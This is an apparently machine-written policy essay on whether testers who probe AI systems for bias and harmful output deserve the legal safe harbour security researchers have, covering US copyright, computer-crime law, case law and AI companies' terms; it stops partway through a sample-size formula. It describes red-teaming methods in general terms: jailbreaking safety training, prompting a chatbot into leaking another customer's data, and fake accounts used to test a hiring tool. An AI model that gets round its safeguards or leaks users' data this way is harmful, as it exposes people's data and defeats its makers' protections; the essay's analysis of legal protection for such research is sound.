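# Should bias and harmful-output testing of AI receive the same legal safe harbour as security research?

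## What protection security researchers have, and what extending it would mean

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that shields a person from legal action or penalty if they meet stated conditions. Since 1998 the United States has built up several partial safe harbours for people who look for security holes in software. They were needed because laws against hacking and breaking digital locks, read literally, can apply to a researcher who finds and reports a hole as well as to a thief who uses it. People who test AI systems for discrimination, or for dangerous and abusive output, often use similar methods, such as opening accounts under false names, feeding a system inputs its makers did not intend, and trying to get round its controls. They mostly lack even this partial protection. Parts of the security industry want to give them the same safe harbour, but how much that would protect them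 depends on the exact terms that security researchers have now.

Three hypothetical testers illustrate the differences. Tester A has an ordinary account with a hosted chatbot, which runs on the company's servers and which customers use over the internet. A types instructions the company did not foresee, and the chatbot reveals another customer's data. A has found a security flaw, which is a weakness that lets someone read, change or disrupt a system or its data without permission.

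Tester B suspects that an AI hiring tool ranks applicants differently by race or sex. B uses several accounts under invented identities to send it several thousand job applications that differ only in the names, and compares the scores. Tester C poses as a distressed 15-year-old to see whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. Neither B nor C reads anyone's data or disrupts anything. They are looking for safety flaws, which are tendencies of an AI system to behave harmfully or unfairly whether or not anyone attacks it.

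All three are outside testers, whom the company neither employs nor hired. Suppose too that all three do good-faith research, meaning they want to get the flaw fixed or the public informed, and they take care to avoid harm. Congress and the Justice Department wrote the existing protection with people like A in mind, even though A's conduct, if anything, looks the most like a burglar's.

### Four kinds of safe harbour

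People use "safe harbour" for at least four different things, and they are worth very different amounts to a tester.

A legal exemption takes an act out of a prohibition, so if the tester meets the conditions, there is no violation for anyone to sue or prosecute over. A defence in court applies later and costs more, because the act still falls within the prohibition and the tester has to persuade a court that the conditions hold, usually after paying a lawyer. Fair use works roughly like this in US copyright law, and British security researchers have long asked for such a defence to computer-crime charges.

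A charging policy is a prosecutor's published statement of which cases the office will not bring. It is free for testers to rely on, but it does not bind private plaintiffs, and the office can withdraw it. The last form of protection is a company's promise, which binds only that company but can cover things no prosecutor controls, such as leaving a tester's account open. In January 2026 HackerOne, a firm that runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, launched a standard promise for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if third parties bring claims, as Johnson (2026) reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

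In AI policy, "safe harbour" can also refer to a government treating a company more leniently if it reports its own faults. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software vendor, describes a Trump administration body urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. This kind of safe harbour protects the maker of a system from its regulators, but it does not protect Testers A, B and C from the maker or from a prosecutor who takes up the maker's complaint.

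### The permanent exception for security testing

The oldest protection is in copyright law. Section 1201 of *Title 17* of the U.S. Code forbids circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Such a measure, here called a digital lock, might be encryption or a password. Software is a copyrighted work, so a researcher who gets past the encryption on a device's code to look for security flaws can break copyright law without pirating anything. The same chapter of *Title 17* provides for civil remedies and criminal penalties.

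Congress wrote several permanent exceptions into the section, and subsection (j) covers "security testing". To qualify, a tester must access a computer, system or network solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw, and must have the authorisation of the owner or operator. The testing must not infringe copyright or violate any other applicable law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers. A tester who meets these conditions may still not qualify, because the statute also lists two factors to weigh. The first is whether the tester used the findings solely to promote the security of the owner or operator, or shared them directly with the developer. The second is whether the tester used and kept the findings in a way that does not help anyone infringe copyright, invade privacy or breach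 security.

This exception is narrow: it suits a consultant whom a bank hires to attack the bank's own network, but offers little to someone who tests a system without permission. Testers also lose the exception if they break any other law, so one who violates the CFAA faces liability under copyright law as well.

Congress set a weaker authorisation requirement in subsection (g), on encryption research, than in subsection (j). Under (g), a person who lawfully obtained the encrypted copy need only have made a good-faith effort to get authorisation before breaking the encryption, so a researcher can be refused and still qualify. But the factors in (g) include whether the person studies encryption technology, works in the field, or has suitable training or experience in it, while (j) has no test of credentials.

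The permanent exception's one real advantage is that it also covers some tools. Section 1201 separately bans making and distributing tools for getting past digital locks, but subsection (j) lifts part of that ban for tools whose sole purpose is permitted security testing.

### The renewable exemption for security research

Congress also allowed temporary exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, decides which uses of copyrighted works the ban on circumvention is hurting. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not interfere with noninfringing uses during the next three years. Good-faith security research has such an exemption. The Federal Register (2024) published the current wording on October 28, 2024, the day it took effect. It sets conditions on the research's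 access, purpose, environment and results.

A researcher can meet the access condition either by working on a "lawfully acquired device or machine on which the computer program operates" or by working on a computer, system or network with the authorisation of its owner or operator. The device route is the main improvement on subsection (j), because someone who buys a router and breaks the lock on its software needs nobody's permission.

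The purpose condition is strict. The researcher must get past the lock solely for good-faith security research, which means accessing a program solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction "of a security flaw or vulnerability". The text does not cover unfairness or harmful output as such.

The work must also take place in an environment "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". Before 2018 the rule required a "controlled environment". The security company Rapid7 (2018) explained that the Librarian removed the word "controlled" in 2018 because it was ambiguous and researchers needed to test in live settings. Rapid7 added that disabling a car on a highway was still not allowed. "Designed to" seems to refer to how the researcher planned the work, so although "any harm" sounds like a standard nobody could meet, a careful researcher who causes some unforeseen nuisance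 can probably still qualify.

The researcher must use the resulting information primarily to promote the "security or safety" of that class of devices, or of the people who use them, and must not use or keep it in a way that facilitates copyright infringement. "Primarily" leaves room for a researcher who also wants a publication or a fee. The word "safety" probably doesn't help Tester B or Tester C, because it describes what the findings are for, and the purpose condition still requires that the researcher was looking for a security flaw. A researcher who unlocked a talking toy to see whether its chatbot encourages self-harm would have the right kind of device and could use the results to promote safety, but would probably still fail the purpose condition.

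Even a researcher who meets every condition has limited protection. The rule states that eligibility "is not a safe harbor from, or defense to, liability" under any other law that applies to the research, such as the CFAA. Breaking another law does not forfeit this exemption, whereas it would forfeit the one in subsection (j). Under the statute, the exemption is also no defence to other claims under the copyright title, so a researcher who makes infringing copies during the work remains liable for them. In its 2018 rule, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, the U.S. Copyright Office explained that the Librarian has no authority to exempt anyone from the ban on trafficking in circumvention tools. A researcher may therefore break a lock lawfully but still run a legal risk by giving a colleague the tools to repeat the experiment.

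The exemption is also temporary and currently runs to October 2027. Specter's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* is one of the requests to renew it, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the exemption for the current round. Renewal looks likely. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register announced on October 28, 2026 that she intends to recommend readopting every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which drew meaningful opposition. The security research exemption would then last until October 2030. Renewal covers only the existing wording, so anyone who wants to widen the exemption, for instance to cover bias testing, has to file a new petition and build a full record of evidence.

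### The 2022 charging policy

Security researchers worry more about the CFAA than about copyright law, because the CFAA makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. In May 2022 the Department of Justice announced a policy that, for the first time, directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. Under that policy, *9-48.000* in the department's manual for federal prosecutors, a prosecutor should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the defendant's conduct consisted of good-faith security research and was intended as such.

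The Department took its definition from the Register of Copyrights' 2021 recommendation on the exemption, and kept most of its terms, including those on sole purpose, security flaws, avoiding harm and use of the results. The policy differs from the current exemption in two ways that matter for AI. First, it covers research that promotes the security or safety of "online services" as well as devices and machines. Second, it does not require that devices be lawfully acquired or that the operator give permission. This makes sense because a researcher with permission would have little need for protection from a law against unauthorised access.

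Much of the policy does not concern research, and this part matters more for Testers B and C. The Department will not bring a case on the theory that someone exceeded their authorised access merely by breaking the terms of service of a website open to the public. Its examples of conduct that might breach a contract but does not by itself violate the CFAA include "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites" and embellishing an online dating profile. B's invented applicants are close to the first example, and C's invented age resembles the second. Both therefore already have some assurance that federal prosecutors won't charge them, as ordinary users who broke a website's rules.

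Tester A's legal position is less secure. The Department says it might prosecute someone who is allowed to use only their own account on a web service and gets into someone else's. A did not log in as another customer. A prosecutor would have to show that code or configuration, not just a contract, restricted access to the other customer's data, and that A knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. That might be hard to show with a chatbot, particularly if the only restriction was a written instruction to the model. If the prosecutor could show it, A would depend on the good-faith clause. The clause fits A well, provided that A stopped once the leak was plain, told the company and did not ask for money to keep quiet. The Department's announcement uses extortion as its standard example of "research" in bad faith.

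The difference between A and B matters once the company objects. Suppose the hiring company sends B a clear written demand to stop, and B carries on. The Department treats people as having no authorisation from the moment they receive and understand such a letter, so B loses the reassurance given to people who merely break rules. A security researcher in the same position could still invoke the good-faith clause, though a prosecutor might well doubt the good faith of someone who ignored the letter. B cannot use the clause at all if "security flaw" has its ordinary meaning, because marking down women does not make a hiring tool insecure. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the Department's wording had given security researchers a lot of clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

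It is unclear how much the policy changed for security researchers. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said at the time that the Department had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research as a crime". If so, the policy mainly put an existing practice in writing. That still has some value, because university lawyers can read a written policy and prosecutors must now consult a specialist computer-crime section before charging any CFAA case. Prosecutors must also inform the Deputy Attorney General if they plan to charge against that section's advice. But the policy says it creates no right enforceable in litigation with the United States, so a defendant charged in breach of it cannot get the case dismissed on that ground.

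The three protections compare as follows.

| | Section 1201(j) | Renewable exemption | 2022 charging policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects against | Claims and charges for breaking a digital lock | Claims and charges for breaking a digital lock | Federal criminal charges under the CFAA |
| Operator's permission | Always needed | Needed unless the researcher lawfully acquired the device | Not needed |
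| What the researcher may look for | Security flaws | Security flaws | Security flaws |
| Avoiding harm | No separate condition | Environment designed to avoid any harm | Manner designed to avoid any harm |
| Use of the findings | A factor: solely for the owner's or operator's security, or shared with the developer | Primarily for the security or safety of that class of devices or their users | The same, with online services added |
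| Effect of breaking another law | Loses the exception | Keeps the exemption, answers for the other breach | Covers CFAA charges only |
| Duration | Permanent | Three years at a time | Until the Department changes it |

### What security researchers still lack

The CFAA allows private lawsuits as well as criminal charges, and the 2022 policy does not limit the lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), objected that the policy "does nothing to lessen the risk" of frivolous or overbroad civil claims against researchers and journalists. *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy*, a law-firm commentary on JD Supra, warned researchers not to treat the policy as a firm assurance against liability. Most testers of commercial AI are probably more likely to be sued than prosecuted, since the company is the one with a reason to object to the testing.

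State law is another gap, because a federal charging policy does not bind state prosecutors. States have their own anti-hacking statutes, some of which the Electronic Frontier Foundation considers broader than the CFAA. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io reviewed ten bills on the most advanced AI models and found that all of them regulate developers and none includes a safe harbour for security research done with an AI model's help. This finding concerns research that uses AI as a tool, not research on AI, but it suggests that the drafters had not considered even familiar security work.

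None of these protections blocks contract claims. The Justice Department wrote that fictional accounts would not lead to CFAA charges, but accepted in the same sentence that they might breach the user's contract with the site. The exemption in copyright law does not cover contracts either. B and C have both very likely broken terms of service, B by inventing identities and C by giving a false age, and a safe harbour that copied the existing ones word for word would leave them as exposed to contract claims as they are now.

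The company can also close the tester's account without going to court, and none of the three protections restricts this. A security researcher with a router on the bench can keep testing it after losing an account, but B and C cannot continue, because they can reach the system only through their accounts. If the company suspends B after the first two hundred applications, B may have too few results to tell bias from chance.

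### Why a hosted system changes the value of the exemption

To meet the exemption's access condition, a tester must either have lawfully acquired the device "on which the computer program operates" or have authorisation from the device's owner or operator. A hosted chatbot runs on servers in a data centre, so Tester A's laptop does not qualify, even if A acquired it lawfully. The exemption therefore covers research on a hosted service only if whoever owns or operates the servers authorises it.

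If the operator does agree, the exemption may add little. Under the statute, circumvention means getting past a lock "without the authority of the copyright owner". Where one company both owns the chatbot's software and runs it, a company that authorised the test has probably authorised the bypass too, leaving no violation to exempt. If the company refuses, the exemption is unavailable, so the decision rests with the company either way.

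The exemption offers some protection when the operator and the copyright owner are different parties. An employer might license a hiring tool from a software vendor and run it on its own machines. The employer could then let a researcher break the vendor's digital lock to look for security flaws, and the vendor's objection would not matter under Section 1201. If the vendor hosts the tool, as online software vendors often do, the employer's consent is not enough. The device route remains available for AI that a person can buy or download, such as a toy with a model inside it or a model whose maker lets anyone run it at home.

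This weakness also affects security researchers, who face the same condition when they probe a hosted payroll system. But the exemption developed around things people own, such as cars and routers, while AI testers very often want to examine hosted systems they don't own. Extending the exemption to them would put them on an equal footing with security researchers, but it would give very little protection to someone testing a chatbot whose company is reluctant to allow it.

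Many AI tests may also break no digital lock, since typing a strange question into a chat window is not obviously circumvention. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Copyright Office turned down a request that year to exempt AI "trustworthiness" research because it fell outside the scope of Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* concluded that good-faith AI research "continues to lack a clear legal safe harbor".

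### Same people, same laws, same conditions

"The same safe harbour" therefore combines three proposals that a person could accept or reject separately: to protect the same people, to protect them from the same laws, and to protect them on the same conditions.

Whether the renewable exemption or the charging policy applies depends on what the researcher was doing and why, not on whether the researcher has a degree or an employer. Treating bias testers and harmful-output testers the same way would mean covering anyone with the right purpose, including hobbyists and journalists. It would also mean defining that purpose in terms as definite as "a security flaw or vulnerability", but "harmful" and "unfair" are much more contested words than "insecure".

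Extending security researchers' existing legal protection unchanged would help Tester A more than B or C. That protection deals with digital locks and federal hacking charges, which reasonably matches the risks A faces. B and C have more to fear from a contract claim or a closed account, and security researchers have no general legal protection against those. A safe harbour that helped B and C would therefore have to give them something security researchers have never had, and it would be odd not to give it to security researchers too.

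Some of the conditions would transfer badly to bias testing. B's several thousand false applications take up a recruiter's time and might push a real candidate down a list, which could conflict with a rule about avoiding "any harm". The findings must also primarily benefit a class of devices or services or the people who use them, but the users of a hiring tool are employers, and B is trying to help applicants. The need for the operator's permission is the greatest difficulty. A company may welcome a private report of a data leak, since its customers would blame it if their data were stolen. It has much less reason to let a stranger test whether its product discriminates, because the results could become evidence against it.

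## Which laws and contracts a test of an AI system can break

A tester's legal risk depends mostly on how they access the system. In the United States, a person who types questions into a chatbot from an ordinary account runs little risk of a criminal charge, even if the questions are meant to make the model misbehave, though they may well have broken the company's terms of service. The criminal risk becomes serious when a tester accesses data meant for someone else or continues after the company has clearly told them to stop.

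### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes

The broadest offence in the CFAA (18 U.S.C. § 1030) is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information by doing so. The information need not be secret, and the offence covers any computer connected to the internet. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five years if the offender sought commercial advantage or private financial gain, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. After an earlier conviction under the Act, the maximum is ten years. A tester who hopes for a reward for reporting a flaw might face the five-year maximum.

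Another offence is intentionally damaging a computer, without authorisation, by sending it a program or command. Damage includes making data or a system unavailable, so a tester could be guilty of this for deliberately flooding a chatbot with queries until it stops working, or for tricking an AI agent into deleting a company's files. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison if the loss reaches $5,000 or the damage threatens public safety. A tester who paces the queries but accidentally slows the service has not committed this offence. However, accidental damage can still be a crime if the tester had no authorisation to access the system.

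Victims can also sue within two years, but usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a one-year period. That loss can include the cost of investigating and repairing the harm, and revenue lost because the service was down. It probably doesn't include revenue lost because customers left after reading that a product is biased.

The broadest offence, and most lawsuits, depend on the word "authorization", which the Act does not define. For years it was unclear whether people who broke a website's rules still had authorization. Two court cases have mostly settled this, and one of them involved almost exactly what Tester B does.

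### *Sandvig v. Barr*

In June 2016 four academics and a journalism non-profit sued the federal government, arguing that the CFAA violated the First Amendment by criminalizing research that broke websites' terms of service. By 2020 only Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, still had a live claim. They wanted to know whether job sites' ranking algorithms discriminate. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), they planned to create profiles for fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs, and check whether race, gender or age affected where the candidates ranked. They named sites including LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor, and accepted that false profiles would break the sites' terms.

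As precautions, they planned to state on every fake profile and job advertisement that it was not real, pay any fees, and keep the load on the sites' servers trivial. Wilson already had funding and a research ethics board's approval.

The government replied that nobody was going to prosecute them, and pointed to Justice Department guidance that cautioned against such cases. But the head of the Department's computer-crime section had testified that a prosecution on similar facts, with minimal harm, was not "impossible", and Judge John Bates held that non-binding policies did not remove a reasonable fear of prosecution. The same objection applies to the 2022 charging policy, although that policy is much more explicit about fictional accounts.

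On March 27, 2020, Bates ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not, by itself, a crime under the CFAA. Terms of service are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they give people poor warning of what is a crime. Enforcing them through criminal law would also turn each website into "its own criminal jurisdiction". Since the statute was ambiguous, he chose the reading more favourable to defendants, which also let him avoid the constitutional question. On that reading, people access a computer without authorisation only if they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password prompt that checks whether the user has a right to the information. Wilson and Mislove would not be bypassing the gate, because they would log in with usernames and passwords they had created themselves.

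Bates did not rule on testers who get in with false or borrowed business credentials, because Wilson and Mislove told the court that their new study would not do this. Wilson had once used borrowed business details to get into another job site. If B's hiring tool takes applications from the public, B is in much the same position as Wilson and Mislove. If the vendor sells the tool only to employers it has checked, and B poses as one with a made-up licence number, *Sandvig* is of little help. The Department of Justice's assurance about terms of service may not help either, because it concerns websites open to the general public, including those where people can register "without human intervention".

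B would also find it hard to copy the precaution of noting on each profile that the applicant isn't real. The note would save recruiters' time, but it might lead an AI model that reads the whole application to mark the application down.

Bates found that the researchers' plan was not a crime, so he dismissed the case as moot without deciding their claim that the First Amendment protects this kind of testing. The ACLU of D.C., in its account of *Sandvig v. Barr*, called the ruling "just one judge's opinion" and noted that no court order stopped the government from prosecuting its clients. Other judges may find the ruling's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. The researchers appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2021 after the Supreme Court decided a similar question.

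### *Van Buren v. United States*

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000 in an FBI sting. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed the judgment because he was entitled to use the database and his improper motive did not change that.

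The Court described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot get into a computer system or a particular part of it. An employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X violates the Act by taking a file from Folder X, but not by taking one from Folder Y, even for a purpose the employer has clearly prohibited.

This removes most of the grounds for treating B or C as a criminal, since both use a service open to them but break its rules of use. The justices were worried about such cases. They objected that the government's reading would criminalise using a pseudonym on Facebook, and cited a brief on online civil-rights testing whose first-named signatory, Kyratso Karahalios, had been an original *Sandvig* plaintiff.

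*Van Buren* binds every American court that applies the CFAA. Its support for *Sandvig* is fairly indirect, although the ACLU of D.C. regarded it as confirming that victory. The Supreme Court cited *Sandvig* only for the Justice Department's testimony about what it might prosecute, and Van Buren had broken his employer's policy, not a website's terms. In a footnote, the Court also declined to decide whether only technological barriers count as gates or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" can as well.

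Orin Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, said he was puzzled by the footnote, because the case had seemed to be about whether a policy matters. Kerr is a law professor who has long argued for a narrow reading of the Act, and Bates took the idea of an authentication gate from his work. Kerr concluded that violating terms of service is not a crime, and that the Court had left lower courts to work out which barriers are real and which are only "speed bumps". His conclusion about terms of service seems right for rules about purpose or honesty, but it is less certain for a contract that bars someone from part of a system altogether. The Department of Justice keeps a narrow exception for contracts that entirely prohibit access to particular files or accounts, although it also requires that code or configuration separate those files or accounts from the rest of the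 system.

### Passwords, blocks and bans

Passwords are the easiest case. Another footnote in *Van Buren* links authorisation to checks on a user's credentials, so a tester who guesses a customer's password and logs in as that customer has accessed the account without authorisation. Opening an account under a false name generally isn't unauthorised access, at least where the service accepts anyone who signs up.

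On Kerr's approach, the question is whether the owner made access depend on who the user is, as a password does. A chatbot's safety training usually doesn't do this, since a model that won't explain how to make a poison will usually refuse everyone. A jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse, also doesn't take the user into anybody's files. A jailbreak that produces harmful text is therefore probably not a CFAA violation.

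It is less clear that a test is lawful when it produces another customer's records, as Tester A's did. A could not rely on the chatbot having released the data, because in the Department of Justice's view a barrier need not work to count, and technology often "permits" violations of the Act. A has a better argument about intent, since someone who comes across another customer's data by accident did not intentionally enter anything. Someone who then repeats the method to collect ten more records has entered intentionally.

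Rate limits, which cap how many queries a user can send in a given time, are harder to classify. A tester who spreads queries over several accounts gets more of what any user can have, but doesn't get anyone else's data. Under *Sandvig* that would not be enough for a crime, because bypassing code matters only if the code checks who the user is. A court that took a broader view of what counts as a gate could decide differently, particularly if the company had used a technical block against one known tester.

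Testing a system after being personally banned from it carries the most risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have chosen to share their passwords. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, explains that anyone who continues after a cease-and-desist letter is acting without authorisation. Bates did not have to decide this in *Sandvig*, because nobody had sent Wilson and Mislove a letter. If the rule holds, a company cannot make bias testing a crime by forbidding it in its terms of service, but it may be able to make it a crime for a particular tester by sending that person a letter.

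The Ninth Circuit ruled on the Act again in August 2026, in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that shops on Amazon from users' own accounts. In March a trial judge had granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the users', according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court vacated the injunction. It held that the user "accesses" Amazon's computers, because Comet works through the user's browser and Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, according to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026).

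By the same reasoning, someone who writes a testing tool for volunteers to run from their own accounts seems safer than before, but the volunteers would be the ones accessing the site. The court limited its ruling to the facts of the case, and it decided who accesses a site, not whether a letter can withdraw permission.

### Digital locks and state law

Section 1201 is a smaller worry for most AI testers because, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office took the view in 2024 that jailbreak prompts alone do not violate it. An injured party can claim $200 to $2,500 from someone who does break a digital lock, for each act of circumvention, without proving its losses. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and reach five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence.

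*Van Buren* does not control how state courts read their own computer-crime laws. California's law is particularly important because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. It allows up to three years in prison for the more serious offences, and a company can sue under it without showing $5,000 of loss. Its wording also differs from the CFAA's, and one of its offences, knowingly accessing a computer and then taking or using data without permission, could cover someone who was allowed to access the computer. In the Perplexity case the Ninth Circuit reached the same result under California law as under the CFAA, but only on who does the accessing. None of the ten bills reviewed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* adds an offence for researchers.

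### What the companies' terms forbid

Breach of contract is the violation testers are most likely to commit, because AI companies expressly forbid several things that testers do. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, 2026, cover individual users of ChatGPT. They forbid users to get round rate limits or to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is a fair description of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since October 8, 2025, also forbid bypassing the company's "systems or protective measures". Neither company makes an exception in these clauses for people who mean to report what they find.

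Both companies require accurate registration details. Their lists of forbidden uses don't limit the number of accounts, but a tester who signs up under an invented name breaches the terms with the first one. Giving a false date of birth is also a breach, though C could register honestly and claim to be 15 only in the conversation. Even then, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid using its services for the "promotion or facilitation" of self-harm. C is doing neither, but an automated filter might flag the test as a violation.

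The rules on automated queries depend on how the tester connects. OpenAI forbids ChatGPT users to extract output "automatically or programmatically". Anthropic forbids bots and scripts unless it has given permission or the user has an API key, a credential that lets a program send queries directly. Neither company's list of prohibited uses mentions benchmarking, and someone measuring bias with thousands of harmless prompts can probably stay within the terms by using the API. A jailbreak test would still break the terms, at least at OpenAI, because a June 2025 copy of its agreement for business and API customers also bans bypassing safety mitigations.

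Some of Anthropic's consumer terms go further than OpenAI's. Users may not use the service "to deceive any person", or do anything that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to harm, including harm to its reputation. Read literally, the second ban could cover an accurate but damaging report on bias. Individual users also agree to compensate Anthropic for its losses and reasonable legal fees if they break the terms. OpenAI asks for a similar promise only from businesses and organisations, which presumably include universities.

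A company's easiest response is to close the account. OpenAI can do this if it determines that a user has broken the terms or might cause harm, and the user can appeal to its support team. Anthropic revised its usage policy, effective November 12, 2026. According to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, the company may now warn users or limit their access as well as suspend them, and researchers can apply to a Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards. That programme would probably suit A better than B or C.

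Suing for breach of contract is slower and often recovers little, because the company generally has to show what the breach cost it. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to arbitration, although the company can ask a court to order a stop to abuse of its services. The threat of a lawsuit can still deter researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers fear both lawsuits and suspension, and that companies had already suspended some accounts.

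X Corp. sued two non-profits that had scraped tweets to study hate speech, and later asked the Ninth Circuit to revive its claims. At a hearing around the end of September 2026, the judges seemed sceptical, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. If the court rules that way, an AI company that sued over an accurate bias report would struggle to recover much. The tester would still have to pay for a defence, possibly through an appeal, as in X's case.

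### Personal data in the output

Privacy law matters when a system reveals information about real people, either by leaking a customer's records or by repeating something from its training data. The United States has no general federal privacy statute that covers an individual researcher, and state privacy laws mostly regulate businesses above a certain size. A tester who publishes someone's private details could still face a lawsuit from that person.

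European law is stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation applies to anyone who handles personal data beyond purely personal or household purposes, so it can cover an independent researcher. Regulators can fine violators up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, although the regulation makes some allowance for research and journalism. The risk grows with the amount of personal data a tester keeps. A can limit it by keeping only one redacted screenshot, which is enough to prove the leak. B faces almost no risk if every applicant is invented, but would face more if the applications were real people's CVs with the names changed.

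### The three testers compared

The table assumes that each tester did only what the original example described and has not received a demand to stop. It leaves out the criminal law on illegal images, which can apply however a tester obtains them.

| Source of risk | Main penalty | Tester A (data leak) | Tester B (hiring bias) | Tester C (self-harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, criminal | Up to 1 year for a basic first offence | Uncertain: was the data behind a gate, and did A mean to get it? | Low if the tool is open to the public | Low |
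| CFAA, civil | Damages or a court order, usually only above $5,000 of loss | Possible, for the cost of investigating the leak | Low | Low |
| Section 1201 | $200 to $2,500 per act | Low: prompting alone breaks no lock | Low | Low |
| State computer-crime law | Varies; up to 3 years in California | Uncertain, and may be broader than the CFAA | Probably low, but varies by state | Probably low, but varies by state |
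| Terms of service | Loss of the account, damages or a court order | Likely breach if A got round a safeguard | Very likely breach: invented identities, perhaps automated queries | Likely breach if C registered with a false age |
| Privacy law | Lawsuits; large fines in Europe | Real, because A has seen a customer's data | Low if the applicants are invented | Low |

A demand to stop would change the CFAA rows for all three. Before one arrives, B and C have probably committed no federal computer crime under *Van Buren*, so the charging policy's silence on non-security testing matters less to them than HackerOne implied in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a submission to the White House science office.

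## How safety flaws differ from security flaws

Most of the legal protection for security researchers applies only if they are looking for security flaws. Testers B and C are looking for a different kind of flaw. That is a good reason to exclude them only if the two kinds differ in ways that should matter legally, and if people can tell them apart in practice.

### Two definitions

A security flaw lets someone read, change or disrupt a system or its data without permission. Security engineers call the three properties it threatens confidentiality, integrity and availability.

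The main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities relies on the same triad. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern its entries, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition also covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", a looser test. Behaviour with no security impact should stay out of the catalogue.

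An AI system that harms people has a safety flaw, however secure it is. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of bias. The paper separates the two fields by intent, with safety dealing with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks. This distinction explains why the fields have different tools, but it would make an awkward legal test. A chatbot might give the same dangerous answer to a confused user and to an attacker, and the tester who finds it may not know which of them is more likely to receive it.

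Typical flaws of each kind differ on six points.

| | Typical security flaw | Typical safety flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm need an attacker? | Yes | No, ordinary use is enough |
| Does someone cross a permission? | Usually | Usually not |
| Does one demonstration prove it? | Usually | Sometimes, but bias needs a large sample |
| Can the maker patch it? | Usually, by correcting code | Often only by retraining the model or limiting its use |
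| Does it carry over to other systems? | Yes, where they share the code | Hard to predict without testing each one |
| Do people agree that it is a flaw? | Mostly | Often not |

Whether a flaw needs an attacker affects when it causes harm. A's data leak is only a risk until someone exploits it, so keeping it secret for a few weeks may protect customers. B's tool treats applicants unfairly every time it ranks them, so secrecy does not help them.

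### How many applications it takes to find a bias

A security researcher needs only one leaked record to show that a chatbot leaks data. A bias researcher has to show that two rates differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose a hiring tool leads to call-backs for 30% of applicants with men's names and 27% of equally qualified applicants with women's names. The researcher would have to send many applications to detect that gap reliably.

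B first has to decide how much error to accept. Testing at the 5% level means that if the tool in fact treated both groups alike, B would wrongly report a gap 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the gap is real, B has an 80% chance of detecting it. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of applications in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two call-back rates. Both z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution, with z₁ = 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ = 0.842 for 80% power.

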